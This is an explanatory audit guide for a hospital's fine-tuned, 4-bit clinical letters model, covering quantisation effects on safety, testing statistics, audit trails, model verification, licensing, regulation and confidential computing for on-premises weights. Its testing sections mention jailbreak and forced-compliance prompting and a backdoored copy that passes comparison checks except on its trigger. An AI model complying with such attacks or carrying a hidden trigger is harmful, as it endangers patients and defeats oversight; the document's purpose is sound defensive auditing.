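Tests of the merged 16-bit model don't establish how the 4-bit production model behaves. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared the original and 4-bit versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that harmful responses could become more or less frequent. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The drop wasn't a clear improvement in safety, because the 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Qwen2.5 got worse on a different test, in which Kaya forced its reply to begin with eight tokens of compliance. It went on to produce harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

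To test whether any errors of that size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random errors of equal size. On average, these substitutes hardly changed behaviour. Scaling the real errors up or down changed it almost in proportion, so the effect depends on exactly how a conversion rounds the weights. One common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not shift either model's behaviour. In an earlier audit that Kaya cites, some conversions changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M file changed them by more than 3 points. These results are a reason to prefer Q4_K_M, but the converted model still needs testing, especially when it is about twenty times the size of Kaya's.

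Refusal rates didn't change significantly in Kaya's 8-bit versions, but between 3% and 10% of prompts got a different verdict. A single prompt that the original refused and the converted model answered is therefore weak evidence that quantisation changed how often the model refuses, and an auditor needs to compare the overall rates.

### The before-and-after tests

The auditor should ask the group to test the base model, the merged 16-bit model and the 4-bit production model on the same prompts, with the chat template and settings used in production. If the results differ, comparing the three versions shows whether fine-tuning or quantisation caused the change.

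The prompts need to include general harmful requests, alarming but legitimate clinical questions that the model should answer, and ordinary cases in which software can check the doses, allergies and patient details. Kaplan found that fine-tuning changed some behaviours a lot but hardly changed an overall score, so the report should give each result separately.

With the same prompts on both sides, only those whose verdict changed affect the comparison. In Kaya's test of Llama, 54 of the 400 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed the other way:

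change = (54 − 13) ÷ 400 ≈ 10 percentage points

z = (54 − 13) ÷ √(54 + 13) ≈ 5.0

A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose that in the hospital's test 20 prompts changed from refusal to compliance and 12 changed the other way. The rise would be 2 points and z only 1.4. Reporting "no change" would still be wrong, because the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 5. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. The board can then decide whether to accept a possible rise of about 5 points or ask for more prompts.

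Several other precautions are worth the trouble:

- Test the unchanged model against itself. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much of any later difference is noise.
- Test a model with a known fault. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice with a rising share of harmful answers, to find out how much the test could detect. The group could do the same with a few wrong doses, on an isolated machine, and delete the faulty model afterwards.
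- If the model can reason before answering, test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, and with reasoning on it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could expose a fault that the tests missed.
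- Have people check a sample of the verdicts, and let the model finish its replies. Kaya's automatic judge found harm in about 21% of one model's replies and Kaya in about 38%, mostly because the replies stopped after 128 tokens, just as the harmful part began.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) goes further and calls for several rounds of fine-tuning as well as several rounds of testing. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how risky a training method is. The hospital runs only one adapter, so it would do better to spend the money on testing that adapter thoroughly and to repeat the tests whenever it trains another.

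### An audit trail for the letters model

The hashes, test results and approvals are of little use if they are scattered across different people's mailboxes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes putting them all in one chronological log. Training software adds an entry when a run starts, when it saves a checkpoint and when a test finishes. The server adds one when it loads a model or someone changes its settings. People add approvals, waivers of a normal rule and formal statements such as "these letters contain no names", each with a record of who decided, why, and for which model.

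As in Sharif's chain of signed records, each entry's hash also depends on the entry before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(contents of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

If someone later edits an approval, its hash no longer matches and the auditor's software finds the break. The chain alone doesn't stop someone with full control of the log from rewriting every entry after the edit or deleting the last few. The hospital should therefore send the latest hash every day to someone outside the team, such as its auditor. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamps or signatures for the same purpose.

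They illustrate the idea with an assistant that drafts visit notes. Months after the assistant is introduced, a patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, and many of the notes involved came from the assistant. The investigators need to know which version wrote each note, what instructions it had at the time, how often doctors accepted the draft almost unchanged, and who approved its wider use. If the letters model wrote a wrong dose, investigators could use the letter's version identifier to trace it back through the 4-bit file, the merge and the adapter to the dataset, and to find every other letter from the same version.

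The supply chain crosses company boundaries, and suppliers won't hand over their full logs. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company publish a signed reference to a log entry, giving the model's version and hash but not the confidential details. A contractor that trained the adapter could publish one without revealing its methods.

A trail shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another. It also can't reveal that an entry was false when it was recorded. Ojewale and colleagues have written a small open-source library that attaches to common training and serving software, but they describe it as a proof of concept. The library doesn't encrypt the log, so the hospital would have to encrypt the log itself and keep patients' text out of it.

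### Testing which letters the model learned from

Suppose that a contractor trained the adapter and the auditor doubts that it used the approved letters. If the training log is missing, the model's own output may provide some evidence. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, describe a test that needs only prompts and answers:

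1. The auditor sends the model blank or very general prompts, so that the answers reflect its training and not the auditor's wording.
2. Software slightly alters the meaning of those answers, turns them into new prompts and collects more answers, about 2,000 in all.
3. It compares these answers with a sample of the suspected training data, in both their meaning and their characteristic vocabulary.

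The score is high only if both match:

score = similarity of meaning ÷ penalty for different vocabulary

For example, one model trained on an online clinic's conversations scored 0.778 ÷ 1.083 ≈ 0.72 against the clinic's data. Scores against similar conversations written by ChatGPT stayed below 0.5, the threshold for a match. The test then resamples both sets of text many times and reports a match only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0.5.

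Huang and colleagues tested this method on medical and legal data with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over a range of reasonable thresholds, the method detected 95.62% of true cases and gave false alarms in 4.38% of the others. It still worked when the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed the knowledge through another model. It also worked on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned through the company's service, which scored over 0.76 against its real training data and about 0.42 against a decoy.

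These error rates are probably optimistic for a hospital. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing how the same datasets scored, and some cases were close. The weakest true match had a lower limit of 0.513. The decoys also came from clearly different sources, whereas letters from two hospitals that use the same template might look much alike. The test identifies only the source of the data, so a match would support the claim that the contractor used letters like the approved ones. It couldn't show that a particular patient's letter was among them, or that the contractor added nothing else.

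The test is more useful when the hospital suspects that a company has trained a commercial model on the hospital's letters without permission. Huang and colleagues warn that the same technique can extract memorised personal details from a model, so the auditor should run it on the hospital's machines and treat the output as patient data.

### Confirming which model is running

The server may run a different file from the one that was approved. The serving software should repeat the hash check at every load, record the result in the audit trail and refuse any unapproved file. It should hash and load the same copy, from storage that ordinary accounts can't write to, because otherwise someone could swap the file between the check and the load.

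A correct hash does not rule out changes made outside the file. An engineer may have added an adapter at loading, replaced the chat template, or changed a setting that sends some requests to another model. The auditor can catch many such changes by running the approved file on a separate machine and comparing its answers with the production server's.

Under identical conditions, the answers should match exactly. When Kaya generated 100 replies twice from the same weights in the same software, with random sampling turned off, every token matched for both models tested. But if the reference machine has a different type of chip or version of the serving software, its arithmetic rounds slightly differently. Eventually this changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply diverges even though the weights are the same.

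Comparing probabilities is therefore better. The auditor gives both copies the same finished text and records the probability that each assigns to every token in it, so one early difference can't affect the rest of the comparison. Running the approved file on two machines shows how large the normal differences are. Rounding noise should be small and go in both directions, whereas another model would usually differ by more, and consistently. In Kaya's experiments, the average log-probability per token changed by at most 0.002 when the model went from 16 to 8 bits, but by 0.038 to 0.144 at 4 bits, so the comparison would probably detect a host that quietly replaced an 8-bit model with a 4-bit one.

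This check can miss altered weights. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama, the probabilities hardly changed, yet the model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. A copy with a planted backdoor could also match the reference on every input without the trigger. The hash would detect either substitution, so the auditor needs both checks.

Some services return only text. The auditor can then ask the same questions many times and compare the disagreement between the service and the reference with the reference's disagreement with itself. Suppose that the reference contradicts itself on 7% of questions. In 1,000 questions, the auditor would expect about 70 disagreements with an honest copy, and chance would rarely push the number above 86:

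70 + 2 × √(1,000 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 86

A result of 75 would not be concerning, but 200 would need an explanation. The auditor should send the questions at the same rate and from the same accounts as normal work, so that a dishonest host can't easily identify them.

Such checks have found discrepancies in hosted open models. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services hosting four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. The answers from 11 services were measurably different. Quantisation, a different template or a software fault could each cause this, so it doesn't prove bad faith. Those services have probably changed since. But a hospital that moved its letters model to an outside host couldn't assume that the model name on the price list identified the weights the host was running.

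### Flaws in the serving software

An attacker who controls the serving software can read every patient's notes and alter every letter without changing the weights. Early in 2026, attackers broke into the release system of LiteLLM, a widely used program for passing requests to AI models, and published a version that stole cloud passwords and access keys. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a compromised release system can attach valid signatures to malicious software, because the software comes from the official source. The hospital should therefore pin the version of each package, test updates on an isolated machine first, and give the serving account only the passwords it needs.

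The auditor compares the packages listed in the bill of materials with those installed, then looks up the known flaws in each version. Flaws like the memory leak in *Bleeding Llama* matter most on a server that strangers can reach. Some popular serving programs, including vLLM, don't require a password unless the operator sets one. An engineer who opens a server to the whole network for a short test may easily forget to close it again.

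To check, the auditor tries to send a request without a password from the internet, from the guest wireless network and from an ordinary ward computer. All three attempts should fail. The auditor then logs in as a normal user and tries to load an adapter or switch models, which vLLM can allow at runtime if the operator has enabled it. If that works, anyone on the ward could replace the audited model, and the hash recorded that morning would still look correct.

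A security update to the serving program or graphics driver can change the arithmetic, and therefore some of the model's answers, even though the weight file stays the same. The group should install such updates promptly, rerun the comparison with the reference copy, and record both the update and the comparison in the audit trail.

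## Checking licences and legal duties

The hospital group may breach the terms on which it received the base weights even if the letters model is exactly the file it approved. The developer's licence still applies, even if the community account that republished the folder displayed a more generous one. Governments also impose duties, which depend on how much someone has changed a model, where the weights go and who made them.

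### Terms that travel with the weights

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, alter and sell a model, but each copy passed on must come with the full licence text and the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires a note on any file the sender has changed.

Other licences limit what people may do with a model. Responsible AI Licenses, for instance, ban listed uses such as surveillance. *Hugging Face* figures in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) put them on 12.1% of models, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters like the hospital's model, combines several kinds of condition:

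- Anyone who distributes the weights, or a product that contains them, must pass on the licence and display "Built with Llama".
- A fine-tuned model must have a name that starts with "Llama" if its maker distributes it.
- A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission.
- A use policy bans, among other things, practising medicine without a licence.

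If the hospital had built on Llama 3.3, the use policy would apply from the first day. The first two conditions would apply only once the group gave the model to someone else, such as a contractor or a legally separate hospital.

A contract for a private copy can also limit the number of copies, the buildings that may hold them and the staff who may handle them. The clause on derived weights is the most likely to surprise a customer. If the group must delete "the model and all derivatives" when the contract ends, it would also lose its adapter and the work of training it.

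Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, which no person wrote. If it doesn't, a licence may still bind a customer who accepted it as a contract, but perhaps not someone who got the file from a third party. The auditor can report a missing notice or a copy in the wrong building, but should leave the legal consequences to a lawyer.

### How often the terms disappear

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced models from their training datasets to the GitHub applications that use them. Of 4,077 models labelled as permissively licensed, only 4.2% included the licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Applications documented their own licences much more often (74.2% had both), but only 5.75% kept the notice of a model that had supplied one properly.

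Jewitt and colleagues warn that without these documents a customer's use may fall outside the licence, which would leave the model under ordinary copyright. This reading is cautious, because a developer that labelled its own model "MIT" would probably struggle to sue someone for relying on that label. The risk is greater when the label came from a third party who re-uploaded the model.

Restrictive terms also tend to vanish. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked 362,424 links between a model and an application, using data collected up to April 2025. In 35.5% of them the two licences conflicted, usually because the application had a permissive licence and the model didn't. With the European Commission's own compatibility table, which doesn't account for AI-specific licences, the rate was only 3.2%. Most of the difference comes from one pattern, a model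 under an AI-specific licence in an application under a permissive one. Without that pattern:

(128,568 − 109,214) ÷ 362,424 ≈ 5.3%

The higher figure probably overstates the number of actual breaches. AI licences commonly let developers put their own code under another licence, provided they pass on the model's terms. The researchers also found the links by searching Python code for model names, so many of these applications may contain no weights, only an instruction to download them. Most of the conflicts in the audit also seem easy to fix, since a different licence for the application would have resolved 86.4% of them. A ban on commercial use is harder to resolve, because the developer may have to choose another model.

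Licences drift in the same way between parent models and the models derived from them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* arranged licences in one order, with mostly commercial and restrictive ones first, and found that 84% of licence changes from parent to child moved from earlier to later in that order. The hospital's auditor should therefore read the licence in the developer's own repository, at the commit the group pinned, and compare it with the label on the republished folder.

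### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, launched a coding model named Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). Cursor didn't mention that it had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

The model's origin came out within hours. Intelligibberish's *Cursor's Composer 2 Beats Claude on Coding* (2026) reports that a developer named Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging tool and saw the model's identifier in plain text. The identifier contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. In either case, identifying the model does not seem to have required a statistical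 lineage test.

Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in their interfaces. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2", and WhyOps puts the company's monthly revenue at about eight times the threshold.

Cursor confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

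Moonshot could have waived the display condition in that partnership, but the public statements don't show whether it did. Its approval makes a lawsuit unlikely. An auditor working for one of Cursor's customers would still want a signed confirmation from Moonshot or Fireworks that the agreement covers the product, because without one the product would appear to breach the public licence. The customer might also have had its own reason to ask which base model Cursor used, such as a rule against Chinese models.

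### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to, among other things, keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

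Fine-tuning such a model doesn't usually make someone its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become one only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, a threshold the Commission set in its July 2025 guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that this test applies only to downstream companies. If the original developer keeps training its model, the result still counts as the same model. A downstream company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

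The sum for the letters model uses a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Suppose that the developer trained the base on 15 trillion tokens and the hospital's letters came to 100 million:

training the base = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

threshold = 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴

fine-tuning = 6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹

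2.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ = 50,000

The hospital's training compute is about 50,000 times below the threshold. The hospital would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it, counting every pass over the same letters. Training an adapter takes somewhat less compute than the formula assumes, so the real margin is wider.

Many developers don't publish their training compute. According to Freshfields, the fallback threshold for a modifier that can't find or estimate this figure is one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models. The hospital would be almost 800 times below even the lower threshold.

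If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute to train Composer 2 as was used to train the base model, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor would then be the provider of a new model in the EU, assuming Composer 2 counts as general-purpose.

Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. Cao and colleagues found that a short fine-tuning run can badly weaken a model's refusals, and merging two models takes almost no compute. The Commission ultimately cares whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but the presumption based on compute would leave most such changes outside a provider's duties. Whether or not the hospital counts as a provider, it still has duties under data protection law and possibly medical device rules.

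Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that released its model before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, so an older base model may not yet have all its documents. The Commission can revise its guidelines without new legislation, so the auditor should record which version the calculation used.

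### US export rules

The US has no export classification specifically for model weights as of December 2026. A January 2025 rule would have created one for closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while exempting open-weight models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it on 19 November in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission included the classification for weights.

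Commerce can still act against a single company. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the US. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't block foreign persons alone at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June Commerce dropped the requirement for both models, according to the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

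Mayer Brown doubts the letter's legal basis. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. It would be harder to argue that sealed racks abroad involve no export, because the weights themselves cross a border. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued. If a similar letter covered the hospital's rented model, even an American hospital would have to find out whether its foreign doctors could use it. The group should have a plan in case it loses the model overnight.

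The November rule could also affect the racks because of the chips they contain. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting conditions. A supplier might therefore need a licence before installing racks in a Singapore hospital, even though no rule explicitly covers the weights inside them.

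Export law can do much less about an open-weight model once its developer has published it, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A future licensing scheme might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any such scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

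### Government buyers and state laws

Whether a US agency may buy an AI product can depend on which model the product derives from. An order from the Department of Homeland Security, which became public in October 2026, bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and tells them to remove any they have. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) lists the department's concerns, including possible malware and the transfer of data to servers in China. A downloaded model on an isolated server doesn't send data anywhere, but the order isn't limited to DeepSeek's online service. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems.

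The order applies to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not to a private hospital group unless it supplies a federal agency. The quoted phrase doesn't make clear whether a product counts if its maker used DeepSeek only to generate training data. Lineage tests wouldn't settle this either. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B consists of Llama weights that DeepSeek trained on its own model's answers. A test of the weights would correctly identify Llama as the parent, even though the model is a DeepSeek product. The auditor needs the publisher's name and the training history as well as the test result.

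State laws on frontier AI mostly concern the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as the hospital's base model used. Developers of these models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. New York enacted a similar law that December. The framework could be useful evidence about the rented model, but it may not help with the racks, because a model already on sale might not count as "unreleased".

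### Documents to request

| Source of the duty | Documents | What would be a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Public licence | Licence and notices from the developer's pinned release; list of everyone who received a copy; user and revenue figures if the licence has a threshold | A contractor received the weights without the licence text |
| Private contract | The contract and its amendments; approved sites and subcontractors; deletion records | A backup sits in a building the contract doesn't list |
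| EU AI Act | Training logs with token counts and number of passes; the base model's compute, or the fallback calculation | Nobody can say how much training the contractor did |
| US export rules | The supplier's written classification; any licence or exception; delivery address of the racks; who has access, and from where | The supplier shipped racks to Singapore and has no licence or exception on file |
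| US federal procurement | List of models used in the product; lineage results; the agency's exception, if it has one | A DeepSeek model appears in the list without an exception |
| State frontier-AI laws | The developer's published safety framework and its report on the model version in use | The report describes a different version |

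## Auditing closed weights kept on a customer's premises

The hospital group can hash, test and rebuild its letters model because it has the files. It has no such access to the rented model in its sealed racks, because the developer fears that someone at the hospital will copy the weights. The hospital is also worried that the developer, or the cloud company that maintains the racks, will read what doctors type about their patients.

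Contracts forbid both, but they don't show whether anyone complies. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) argues that promises of "zero data retention" give customers no evidence that the provider's software enforces them. The paper cites a November 2026 investigation in which the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures, including on zero-retention requests, at several companies that run models for others. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such companies, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list.

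### Encrypted memory and signed reports

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. A prompt then sits in memory as plain text, where anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The weights are exposed in the same way. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The processor isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software, and encrypts the program's memory with a temporary key (Confidential AI, *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*). Graphics chips also need protection because they do most of a model's calculations, but most earlier systems covered only the main processor.

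Encrypted memory alone wouldn't satisfy the developer, because the hospital could run its own program in the protected area and have it write the weights to a disk. The developer therefore needs to know which program is running before it releases the key. Remote attestation provides this evidence through the hardware, which records a hash of the software, called a measurement. The hardware then puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.

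The hospital can use the same report to confirm that the software reading its prompts is the version it agreed to. In a design from Google Cloud, the software also creates a key pair for encrypting requests and includes the public key in its report. A doctor's computer can then encrypt a prompt so that only that running copy of the software can read it.

### One launch from start to finish

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open specification called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The hospital's rack suppliers may use another system, but a launch would need much the same steps.

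Two parties first sign a manifest: the developer and a custodian, which runs the service that releases keys. This manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved software measurements and specifies the hardware evidence a machine must provide. Siddique describes the launch in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. For the hospital, it would go roughly like this:

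1. The encrypted weights arrive at the racks. Anyone could copy these files, but the copies would be useless without the key.
2. The serving software starts in the protected area and creates a temporary key pair. It then requests a challenge, a value that works only once, from the key broker, which is the custodian's key-release service.
3. The processor signs a report on its state and the software's. If the manifest requires it, the graphics chip does the same.
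4. The broker checks that the manifest is one it already trusts, that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the chips' certificates, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.
6. The software has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the authorisation lapses, the software must stop serving and wipe the key.

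The report binds three things together:

report = chip's signature on (challenge, software measurement, temporary public key)

The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing a genuine report made before somebody altered the software. The measurement prevents arbitrary programs from obtaining the model key. An attacker could still forward a report from an uncompromised machine, so the model key is encrypted with that machine's public key, and only that machine can decrypt it.

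Siddique ran a public example that makes two requests. The broker released the key to the approved software and refused it to software with a different measurement, reporting that the measurement wasn't on the accepted list. But the example ran no protected hardware and loaded no weights. It used a placeholder key and a synthetic chip report generated by ordinary software.

WCM's 91 public tests have the same limitation. They are split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests, and cover signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the protected one. All 91 passed, which shows that the reference code follows its own rules on invented inputs. The tests don't check a graphics chip's cryptographic evidence. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip and on separate AMD and Intel servers, but a hospital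 would still have to test the machine it plans to use.

The renewal interval needs careful thought. Suppose that each authorisation lasts 24 hours and the software renews it every 6. After the developer withdraws access, the model could run for up to 24 hours. If the broker broke down, the model would run for at least 18 hours before it had to stop:

shortest running time in an outage = 24 − 6 = 18 hours

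A shorter authorisation would let the developer cut off a thief sooner, but would also make a clinic more likely to lose its model during a network fault. The hospital should know these figures in advance, especially after the US export order in June that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

### What AWS promises for its racks

AWS AI Factories are racks that AWS runs in customers' buildings, with Claude and OpenAI's models available on them. AWS says that only its own personnel may operate the infrastructure. This helps protect the weights because the customer's engineers have no administrator account on the machines that hold them. Amazon also says that AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic set. The auditor should ask to see those requirements, since nobody can check that claim without them.

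"Zero operator access" is a promise about what the operator can do, so it mainly addresses the hospital's fear. AWS says its staff and systems have no means of logging in to the host computers, reading their memory or reading customer data on encrypted storage. Amazon extends the promise to its own Trainium chips and to Nvidia's graphics chips through Nitro v7, the latest version of its isolation hardware. The promise also covers Bedrock, the service through which customers call the models, while Bedrock is processing a request. Amazon also says that model providers have no access to customer content and that nobody trains models on it.

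AWS still controls the racks, however. It manages them through a parent Region, a group of its public data centres, so the service isn't fully independent of the public cloud, as Business Quarter points out. Prompts and answers stay in the racks unless the customer chooses to connect to a service in the Region. For example, a hospital engineer who saved transcripts to Amazon's regional storage would send patient data off-site through no fault of AWS. AWS also updates the firmware while the machines keep running, so an attestation report may not match the software running a few days later.

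Several organisations can share one AI Factory if they belong to what AWS calls a trusted community. A hospital that shares racks with a university should ask how AWS separates the two organisations, since preventing access by AWS's staff doesn't by itself prevent access by the university.

### Google's Gemini and Cohere's Model Vault

Google offers several ways to run Gemini on site. In one, the customer buys Google-certified hardware and connects it to the local network. Gemini then runs in confidential virtual machines, which are isolated and have encrypted memory, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The customer's order must include the details Google Cloud needs to manage the software and to attest the machines remotely, which means checking that they are running the expected software. This attestation protects Google's weights. A customer that wanted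 to use the attestation reports to protect its own prompts would have to ask for copies separately.

The hosting company Cirrascale sells Gemini on a Dell server that has eight Nvidia graphics chips and can run with or without a network connection. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) quotes Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, as saying the weights exist only in volatile memory and disappear when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and records a violation, and the customer has to send it back. New versions of Gemini arrive over a private connection or on a replacement server.

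These features protect the weights very well if they work as Driggers describes, but they may not suit a hospital. A disconnected server that loses power would have to reload its weights. The auditor should ask whether the server keeps an encrypted copy on disk, which would need to appear in the list of copies, or whether the hospital would have no model until someone reconnected it.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, runs its Model Vault on dedicated machines that it manages for each customer. The encrypted version, launched in September 2026, combines Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia graphics chips. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read the data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner considers it unclear whether the hardware is verified again for each request or only when the machine starts. Each report could repeat the result from the last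 startup, so a customer should send its own fresh challenge and check that the report contains it.

| Product | What the supplier states | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Factories | No AWS employee can read prompts or memory | Network connections, storage settings and access records; the hardware claim only with AWS's cooperation |
| Gemini on certified hardware | Confidential computing protects weights and prompts | The attestation reports, if Google shares them |
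| Gemini server from Cirrascale | Weights vanish without power; tampering disables the server | Whether the model is gone after a restart with no network; the tamper lock only by sacrificing a server |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read customer data | The report with each answer; the serving code, if Cohere publishes it as planned |
| WCM | A key goes only to approved software on approved hardware | The specification, the code and the 91 tests; each real machine needs its own test |

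On paper, Cohere offers outsiders the most evidence. But its product mainly addresses the customer's fear, because Cohere chooses where its weights run, whereas AWS and Google have to put theirs on someone else's premises.

### Where the protection ends

Hospital staff can be alone with the racks overnight, a level of physical access that few attackers on the internet could get. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE refers to this research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. These attacks generally require someone to reach the hardware and tamper with it, so locked cabinets, numbered seals and cameras still matter. A cabinet with two locks, one for the hospital and one for the supplier, would stop either from opening it alone.

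An attacker who has already extracted a chip's signing key can do more damage by using an ordinary computer to forge a report that it is running the approved software. The report's signature would be valid, so the broker would send the model key to that computer as though the key would be protected there. The broker can reduce this risk by accepting only chips known to be in the racks and raising an alarm if one chip seems to be in two places.

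Everyone also has to trust the chip makers, because their keys authenticate every report. In Model Vault, Intel's Trust Authority confirms that a machine matches the approved configuration, so on a machine with an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and judges its report. The cryptographic flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December also matter here, because a signing method built into a chip may be much harder to replace than the hospital's own keys. The auditor should ask which algorithms the reports use and whether a firmware update could change them.

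The software inside the protected area can have flaws even if the hardware is perfect. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Siddique gives the example of an approved application whose weight-export function would still work after attestation. A bug like the memory leak in *Bleeding Llama* could also expose prompts even if every attestation report were correct.

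Somebody independent therefore has to read the code. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software for Model Vault so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. The auditors would also need to compile the published code and check that its measurement matches the running machine's, or the machine might be running a different program from the one they read. This seems feasible, since OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its WCM toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. If the racks' suppliers won't publish their code, the hospital could ask for an outside reviewer's report that gives the exact measurement of the code reviewed.

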